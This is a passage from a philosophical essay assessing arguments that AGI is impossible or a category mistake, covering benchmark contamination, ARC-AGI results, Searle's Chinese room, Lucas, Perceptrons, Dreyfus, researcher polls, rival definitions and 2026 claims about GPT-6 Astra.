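Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, are poor evidence of general intelligence, because systems may have seen the answers in training and because developers optimise for the tests. They cite a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess what it was. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

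Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench coding problems, on which leading systems had scored close to 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions. A model that remembers a solution may get credit for ability it lacks, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is.

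The essay then turns to SWE-bench Pro, which its designers built to be harder and to limit this kind of contamination. Leading models scored only about 23% when it came out. The essay presents the contrast as striking, while acknowledging that the tasks are longer and harder. But the score shows only what models could do in 2025, so it can't support a claim about what they will never do.

Landgrebe and Smith don't base their argument on any of these results. They say that a faulty test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and that models have continued to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

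### Can models handle anything new?

They make one testable prediction, which is that machines will fail if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material the models have never seen. They say machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, that claim is already false. A chatbot can probably write a limerick about a left-handed dentist from Tromsø who collects harmonicas, even though the request is almost certainly a sequence it has never seen.

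A more charitable reading is that models can recombine familiar patterns but can't handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this better. It places a system in small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work them out by trying things.

High scores on such games would be evidence against the prediction, even on the charitable reading. They wouldn't be decisive, because once a benchmark is out, developers can train their models on similar games. A small game is also much simpler than a workplace or a family, where the rules may change without anyone announcing it.

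Landgrebe and Smith have a more general reason for discounting such results. They say a fixed benchmark is a sample from a fixed distribution, so it can't show how a model will perform when the distribution changes. That is true of any finite set of tests, including those people take. A surgeon qualifies by passing a limited number of exams and completing a limited number of supervised operations, and hospitals then let her operate on patients unlike any she has treated.

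## Is it a category mistake to call a language model intelligent?

Some critics say that a language model is not the sort of thing that could be intelligent, so it is a mistake to call it intelligent whatever its test scores. People who argue about those scores usually assume that a model could be intelligent.

We can test this charge by asking what evidence would change the critic's verdict. Ryle's foreign visitor could tour another ten colleges without finding the University, because he was looking for the wrong kind of thing. But a critic who says that a language model would be intelligent if it could do some further task has accepted that it's the right kind of thing. The dispute is then about what the model can do or how to define intelligence, and the critic hasn't shown a category mistake.

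In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro similarly asks sceptics to name a test that someone could run, that would also count in favour of a person or an animal, and that they won't replace once a machine passes it. One of his examples of someone who failed to do this is Thomas Jefferson. Eighteen prominent men had examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston, and confirmed that she wrote her poems, but Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and no poem could have changed his mind.

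Gilestro treats an unfalsifiable denial of intelligence as defective, but a claim can be unfalsifiable and true. For example, we know without a survey that there are no married bachelors. So a critic who can't name any evidence that would count against the denial hasn't lost the argument, but does have to defend the denial with an argument about the concept of intelligence.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

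Many of the recent charges respond to an article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. Their starting point, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields). They give no exact threshold, and they think it is enough to rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

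Chen and colleagues also argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say leading models have reached the first two.

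They answer several objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no picture of the world | They need only be able to say what would happen if things were different |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
| Models have no bodies | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
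| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

Some of these replies are hasty. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, says that the oracle doesn't answer critics who think general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Another commenter, Daniel Story, says that Chen and colleagues measure intelligence by human tasks, yet dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans. That does look inconsistent, although the word "almost" allows for some exceptions. But Conner and Story dispute what general intelligence includes, and neither has to claim that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have it.

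### Is an approximation of intelligence something else?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that such claims rest on a "conceptual error". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models produce closer and closer statistical approximations of human behaviour.
2. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so matching it doesn't establish the same abilities.
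3. General intelligence requires flexibility, generality and reliability, including in unfamiliar situations.
4. The evidence from real use suggests that models still lack these.
5. So anyone who infers general intelligence from test results is confusing the approximation with the real thing.

They support step 2 with a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

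That's true, but a researcher could find out by giving the pigeons a different task. Gilestro describes such an experiment with bumblebees. Bees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward later did it themselves. They rolled the closest ball, even though the bee they had watched had moved one further away, so they weren't simply copying what they had seen.

Step 4 is likewise a claim about what models do, and it could become false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues name robust performance in unfamiliar situations as the missing evidence, so they accept that a model could in principle supply it. The "conceptual error" they describe is therefore a bad inference, not a category mistake. It's like concluding that a man is rich because he drives an expensive car. The conclusion may be false, because he may have borrowed the car, but it makes sense to call a man rich.

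Their main evidence from language models is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which models and people judged the reliability of news outlets. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they tended to be confident even when the evidence was thin or conflicting. Gilestro objects that the six models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the non-experts in the study did no better than chance. Both points can be right, because a weather forecaster who is correct nine times out of ten is still overconfident if she always claims to be certain. But people are often overconfident too, so overconfidence alone can't rule out general intelligence.

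Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard. But Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent entirely by the rewards it collects, regardless of how it gets them. That standard supports a demand for broader tests, not the complaint that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure.

### Functionalism and systems built to pass

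Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, might be the state that injury causes and that makes an animal protect the injured part, whether the state occurs in neurons or in silicon. If intelligence is also defined by its causal role, a computer could have it.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as though it were. This is closer to behaviourism, because functionalists also care about what happens between the input and the output.

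The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who also commented on Daily Nous, illustrates the difference with a look-up table. A large enough table could list a sensible reply to every possible message, but nobody would call it intelligent. A functionalist can agree, because nothing in the table does the job of remembering, planning or weighing evidence.

Nobody could build the table, because 30 letters and punctuation marks allow more than $10^{147}$ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impractical but correctly says the example still shows that intelligence isn't the same thing as good output. Good output can still be evidence of intelligence, because a real system has to produce it by some more compact method.

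Researchers can also look for that method. Gilestro cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found an accurate representation of the board inside the network, though nobody had given the model one. Gilestro accepts that this may not amount to understanding, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models track only which words or moves tend to occur together.

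Salvaggio's main objection is that engineers designed language models to deceive functionalists, and that it's circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. Training a system to pass a test can make passing much weaker evidence of intelligence. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being intelligent before the test, and an intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. If an unintelligent system would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the chance of intelligence to about 91%. If engineers have trained the unintelligent system until it passes 60% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only about 14%.

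So training a system for a test can make that test nearly worthless, but not others, and an examiner can write a new one. For some tasks there is also little difference between faking the task and doing it. Salvaggio himself accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

His own definition is harder to test. He describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, through an impulse to produce and resolve doubt, and he doesn't explain how to detect this state in a machine or a person. But he also complains that current systems don't behave as if they valued truth, which suggests that he would accept better behaviour as some evidence of intelligence.

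In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know they built language models to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any mention of intelligence. He allows that AGI may be possible in principle, but would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

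Some evidence would meet this standard, but no machine whose makers fully understood it could ever supply that evidence. The same standard would count against people if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Gilestro imagines finding a language model identical to one of ours on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. Vannacci's objection wouldn't apply to that model, even though the two models would work in exactly the same way. Two explanations can also both be true. A chess program may take a bishop because current flowed through its transistors and because the bishop was undefended.

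### Decoys

The critics who cite Ryle by name are van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are objecting to psychologists who want to replace the human participants in their experiments with AI systems. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can create human-level cognition through machine learning in a realistic amount of time.
2. So any system that companies build soon will be only a decoy.
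3. So confusing such a system with a human mind is a "category error".

Step 1 relies on the Ingenia theorem, which is about arbitrary data rather than human behaviour. But even if that step were sound, step 3 wouldn't follow. A duck that lands beside a wooden decoy has made an ordinary mistake, which it can discover by swimming closer. Van Rooij and Guest likewise say that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, easily expose AI decoys. If failing such tests shows that a system is a decoy, then passing a wide range of them should be some evidence that it isn't.

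They also can't object that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to think, because they accept that very different mechanisms can carry out the same computation, just as digital and analogue clocks both tell the time. They are still right that a language model isn't a human mind, and a psychologist who surveyed a thousand copies of one might learn very little about people. But something can be intelligent without having a human mind, as an octopus can.

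Ryle's term better fits their separate objection to treating AI systems as theories of the mind, since an artefact isn't a theory, just as a thermometer isn't a theory of heat. But that objection doesn't settle whether the artefact is intelligent.

### Searle's Chinese room

The older source for many of these arguments is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He thinks a computer running the same program wouldn't either. He later set out the argument in steps:

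1. Programs are formal rules for handling symbols (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents with meaning (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself isn't sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program isn't by itself sufficient for having a mind.

No test score could change this verdict. In *Minds, Brains, and Science*, Searle wrote that thoughts and feelings involve more than syntax, so a computer is "by definition" unable to duplicate them, however well it simulates them. Of the arguments so far, this comes closest to alleging a category mistake. But Searle thinks the claim that a program understands Chinese just by running is false and its negation is true. If the claim were a category mistake, both would be meaningless on the most popular theory of category mistakes.

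The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does the work of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. The whole system might understand it, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents reply that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it doesn't, and neither side has an experiment that would settle this.

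Searle also compared computer models of the mind to models of the weather, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a program that simulates a calculator does actual arithmetic. If intelligence means understanding in Searle's sense, simulating it may not produce it, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. Most definitions of AGI, however, concern what a system can do, and by those definitions simulated intelligence is real intelligence, as simulated arithmetic is real arithmetic. A machine could meet them without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

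Searle accepted that machines can think. "We are precisely such machines," he wrote of human beings. He held that a machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's to think, and that a program alone doesn't provide them. So even if he is right, AGI isn't a contradiction in terms.

### Who owes an argument?

Gilestro finds a similar argument in the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls AI "agency without intelligence". The argument is that intelligence requires processing meanings and language models process only the form of texts, so they have no intelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gilestro complains that Floridi never says what observation would show that a model was processing meanings, so nobody can check the claim that models don't.

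Gilestro concludes that people who flatly deny that language models are intelligent must now give a positive argument for their view. He admits that this is his most contested claim, and he allows that sceptics can still reasonably doubt that models understand what they write or have goals of their own, provided they say what would settle the matter. He also makes his strongest claims about complete systems with memory and tools, and very few about a model that has had only its initial training.

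The claim seems fair in this limited form, but it applies to both sides. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, and he concedes that a sceptic could count all text as a single environment. Someone who says that a model is generally intelligent must therefore provide evidence of the breadth and reliability that Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for. Searle did offer a positive argument, the Chinese room, whether or not it succeeds.

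### Charges that really are about categories

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said in 1934 that "a machine thinks" seems nonsensical, as though someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. A 1958 dictionary included "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of a machine.

Rapaport thinks that most people no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction. Alan Turing predicted this in 1950, when he wrote that the use of words would change. The word "computer" had already changed meaning, having once referred only to people who did calculations. But a change in usage doesn't show that earlier speakers were wrong. People talk about smartphones without believing that a phone is clever. Someone who thinks "intelligent" has merely acquired a second meaning can still say that machines lack intelligence in the original sense.

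*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) gives a different reason to think that people put AI in the wrong category. It proposes seeing AI as a relationship between technology and people, in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive labour, as an abacus does for mental arithmetic. If "AI" names a relationship, then asking how intelligent an AI is would be odd, like asking how much a friendship weighs. But the artefact in that relationship could still be intelligent, just as a person in a friendship has a weight.

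It does seem to be a category mistake to call a model's parameters intelligent. They are a file of numbers, and calling the file intelligent is like calling a musical score loud. The speaker can easily correct this by saying that the running system is intelligent, just as the performance of a score is loud.

### Ryle as an awkward ally

Ryle would probably not have welcomed some of the arguments that use his term. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only because a hidden act of thinking comes before it. People can also think well or badly, so each act of thinking would need an earlier one to make it intelligent, and so on without end.

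Ryle thought people judge whether an act is intelligent by looking at what else the person does. If a drunk man makes a brilliant chess move, spectators will call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he probably wouldn't repeat the move in the same position, and he can't explain it. They don't have to inspect a hidden mental process behind the move. In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reads both Ryle and Turing as tying intelligence to behaviour that suits a range of circumstances.

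This fits the demand by Quattrociocchi and colleagues for tests in unfamiliar situations, but not Salvaggio's idea of an inner state. A critic who grants that a system does everything an intelligent person does, and then asks where its intelligence is, seems rather like the visitor who asks where the University is.

Ryle doesn't simply support Chen and colleagues either. He held that someone exercising an intelligent ability, unlike someone acting from mere habit, learns from each performance and adjusts the next. A critic could object that a model with frozen weights doesn't learn from its conversations in this way, and a defender could reply that it can still use corrections from earlier messages or saved notes. They could then test how much the system improves with practice.

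## How have earlier impossibility arguments fared, and who makes the present ones?

Critics tried to prove limits on machine intelligence long before anyone built a language model. The best-known attempts were by J. R. Lucas, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and by Hubert Dreyfus. In each case, people drew conclusions that went beyond what had been proved.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

Lucas, a philosopher, argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that the mind can't be a machine. He relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "F has no proof of this sentence". Lucas's argument goes roughly like this:

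1. A machine that proves mathematical statements works like some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.
3. A mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, and the same goes for every other machine.

Gödel proved step 2, but nobody has proved step 3. The mathematician can prove that G is true *if F is consistent*, but F can prove that too, as Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960. To drop the "if", she has to know that F is consistent. She may reasonably claim to know this when F is basic arithmetic, but here F has to cover everything she could ever prove, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from a system of logic before Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

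Lucas answered that people's contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, because people correct them once they notice. But a machine could correct its mistakes too, and trying to be consistent doesn't guarantee consistency. This kind of argument doesn't rule out an intelligent machine that makes mistakes, as Turing had recognized in 1947 when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem doesn't rule one out either, because it is about accurate, trusted systems.

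### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

*Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold, θ. It can't even detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, it would have to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
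|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| On | Off | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| Off | On | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| On | On | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last row.

The book's main results are more general and cover perceptrons whose inputs are features of a picture, each of which depends on several pixels. Such a perceptron can compute whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one feature depends on all the pixels.

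These theorems still hold, but an extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layered networks could compute such functions, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would prove "sterile", but they described this as an intuition for other researchers to confirm or reject.

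Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and historians disagree about how much it drove money and people out of the field. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Developers still use it to train language models.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

Dreyfus, a philosopher, compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He mainly criticized symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a program to apply. He argued that people mostly rely on know-how that they can't put into rules. For example, a person at a party stands at a suitable distance from a stranger without consulting a rule. Even if there were a rule, she would have to judge whether it applied in a noisy room, and a further rule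 for that would raise the same problem.

Later events partly bore him out. The expert systems of the 1980s often failed on cases their programmers hadn't foreseen, and Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, hasn't produced a machine with general common sense. He was less accurate about chess. In 1967 he lost a game to a program, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

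Dreyfus's argument about rules doesn't apply directly to a network that learns from examples, because nobody has to state the rules. He recognised this, and in the 1992 edition of his book he raised a separate doubt, that a network might not generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and kind of body. That could be true, but the failures of symbolic AI are not evidence for it.

### How much does the record count?

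These three arguments aren't a random sample, since they are famous partly because people find their failures instructive. If they were, they would be weak evidence about the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives an argument a one in five chance of success after three failures. Someone could equally well pick the case of squaring the circle with ruler and compass. The French Academy of Sciences stopped reading attempts in 1775, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done.

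Optimists about AI have a poor record too. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His mistake doesn't show that every later forecast must be wrong.

Lucas's argument needed an extra premise about human consistency, and readers of *Perceptrons* applied a theorem to networks it didn't cover. Similar mistakes are worth looking for in a new proof, but the earlier ones don't show that it contains any. Guerzhoy's reply to the Ingenia theorem would be just as strong if the earlier impossibility arguments had all succeeded.

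### Who makes the present arguments?

The present critics come from several fields, including AI itself. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists who worked with theoretical computer scientists, among others, on the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that machine learning can't create human-level cognition in a realistic time. Barry Smith, a philosopher, and Jobst Landgrebe, who has run an AI company, conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Perrier, who claims only that strong self-modification may undermine identity, has also worked on quantum computing, where researchers routinely use commutators. Panigrahy and Sharan study the theory of machine learning.

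In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025), from a physics department in Hanoi, argues that today's kinds of neural network can't produce AGI at any scale. Bui calls them a "sophisticated sponge" that lacks the structure intelligence needs. The paper also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would require, so its objection is to these networks rather than to the concept of AGI.

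Only some of this work has gone through peer review. The Ingenia theorem and Guerzhoy's reply appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Perrier's and Bui's papers are preprints and apparently have no published replies yet. Landgrebe and Smith made their case in a book, and Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, answered it. The exchange in *Nature* about whether AGI has arrived consists of an opinion article and letters, which journals don't usually send to referees.

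Peer review is only limited evidence that these proofs are sound. If Guerzhoy is right, the referees missed the switch from human behaviour to arbitrary data. Most of the proofs are short enough for a patient reader to check.

### What do researchers think about scaling?

The best-known evidence of wider scepticism is the AAAI poll. According to TechSpot, 76% of its 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would lead to AGI. The poll accompanied a report that the AAAI (2025) published in March 2025, which covers AGI as one of its 17 topics. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

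Fortune (2025) gives the question's wording as "scaling up current approaches" and presents the answer as support for Yann LeCun. But the LeCun remark it quotes is only about large language models, while the question covers every current approach. TechSpot describes scaling up more narrowly, as adding computing power and data to current models.

The poll can't distinguish respondents who thought AGI was a contradiction from those who expected it to come from a new method, because both would have answered "very unlikely". Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, regards the huge investment in scaling as misplaced, but he evidently thinks machines more capable than people are possible, since he has spent years warning about them.

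Other surveys suggest that many researchers agree with him. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same experts didn't expect a 50% chance of full automation of labour until 2116, so their answers depended heavily on the question. Even so, anyone who thinks such a machine is a contradiction should give it no chance in any year.

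According to a forum post by Teun van der Weij, 67% of respondents to the AAAI poll were academics and 19% were from companies. The Decoder adds that 60% expected human-like thinking to need methods that were at least half based on symbolic AI, the approach Dreyfus criticized.

No later poll seems to have repeated the question about scaling. Models have improved a great deal since, but this doesn't show that the majority was wrong, because developers have changed their methods as well as their budgets. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to years of research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It is debatable whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

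### Definitions that disagree with each other

Some critics argue that AGI is incoherent because its definitions are incompatible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a clear example of the disagreement. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and asks what follows on different kinds of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the author reached these verdicts:

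| What the definition measures | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of both performance and breadth | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Ability to replace human workers | Unclear without evidence from workplaces |
| Nothing, because the term is too loose to measure | The question has no yes-or-no answer |

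He did all the scoring himself and says other people still need to test the method. No row of the table shows a contradiction. If one airline calls a bag "large" above 50 litres and another above 60, a 55-litre bag is large only for the first. Neither rule contradicts itself, and a 70-litre bag is large by both.

Rival definitions of AGI can also apply to the same machine. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) contrasts *Levels of AGI*, which leaves out physical tasks, with Steve Wozniak's test, which requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. A robot that passed every desk-based test and made the coffee would satisfy both, because leaving physical skill out of a definition doesn't forbid it. To show a contradiction, a critic would need one definition that requires something another forbids, and a reason why an AGI must satisfy both.

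Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that definitions of AGI embrace "incompatible values". They compare intelligence to health because both words describe something and also praise it. A definition based on economically valuable work implies that other work matters less, and people can reasonably object to that. But they add that many of the differences are matters of emphasis and aren't mutually exclusive. They also warn sceptics against treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is, and that warning applies to anyone trying to refute AGI with a single proof.

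W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept doesn't help the critic much either. Gallie's examples included democracy and art, and art exists even though people have argued for centuries about what counts as art. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival users all recognise the same original example.

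### Who benefits from a vague term?

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are more interested in how the term "AGI" benefits the people who use it. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe following. They say that promises of AGI help attract public money, excuse companies from accountability and justify limits on regulation. One of their examples is a ten-year ban on state-level AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed as part of a spending bill.

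They also mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. This is among the most precise definitions anyone has proposed, but neither precision nor good motives guarantees a sensible definition. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a fairly unintelligent product could be very profitable.

Hanna and Bender's account gives readers a reason to ask who chose a definition and what they stand to gain when someone meets it. It doesn't show that the definition is contradictory, because people can have a stake in a definition that is possible to meet.

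### Is AGI a degenerating research programme?

Another argument is that the changing definitions are evidence that the whole field has gone wrong. It draws on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they can adjust when something doesn't fit. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Newton's physics was progressive because, among other things, Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet.

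According to these critics, researchers have kept changing the definition of AGI. They abandoned the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, when programs became good at it. Then they defined AGI by levels of performance, then by economic value, and finally in ways that existing systems already satisfy.

The dates don't fit this story well. OpenAI's economic definition is from 2018, five years before *Levels of AGI*, and Legg and Hutter published their formula in 2007. The bar has also moved up in some uses. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now use "AGI" for what specialists used to call superintelligence.

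Treating the definition as part of a theory is also a problem. Nguyen argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that ideas of intelligence are better understood as "interpretive lenses", each bringing out different abilities, than as a hard core in Lakatos's sense. A definition of a goal makes no predictions by itself. If someone promises AGI by a certain date and then lowers the standard to meet that date, it is fair to criticize the forecast.

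Lakatos judged research programmes by their predictions, and researchers can use scaling laws to estimate a network's final error before training it. Nguyen says that these laws have held across many orders of magnitude, but also that deep learning has few theories that apply over such a wide range. Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, calls the laws merely "empirical observations", like Moore's Law. The laws don't define an error rate that would amount to general intelligence, so the programme looks progressive about error but much less clearly so about AGI.

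Sceptics' predictions need the same scrutiny. Some took very low scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to confirm that models couldn't handle new problems. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on these puzzles.

A degenerating programme can recover. In 1815, William Prout proposed that all atomic weights were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was one of many exceptions until chemists learned in the twentieth century that it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37.

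### The claims that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," though Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI didn't officially declare that it had built AGI.

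Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less guarded and posted that "AGI has arrived", according to Daily Pakistan's *'GPT Astra brings AI to Human Intelligence' as Nvidia Chief drops bombshell*. He had said the same earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he meant then an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

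Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with unexplained rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The second is arguably closer to how people play, since a person doesn't have to write down everything she wants to remember.

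In the second set-up, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This surprised the testers, who had expected people to remain more efficient. The result is evidence, at least for small games, against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar material.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that its games are too limited to show that a system can do this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

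It also isn't clear that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional work.

People who championed AGI long before the present companies did also disagree. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds it faster than he is, but unable to do anything he couldn't do himself. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than people while reading far less. ARC Prize measures a different kind of efficiency, counting moves within a game and ignoring everything a model read beforehand. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, however, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put into words.

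If any claim that AGI has arrived is true, then AGI is possible in the sense the speaker meant. An app worth a billion dollars would prove Huang's earlier point, but it would not show that AGI is possible under ARC Prize's definition.

By late November, ARC Prize's results page for ARC-AGI-3 listed a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 and scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. ARC Prize had already said in September that it was looking into how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.
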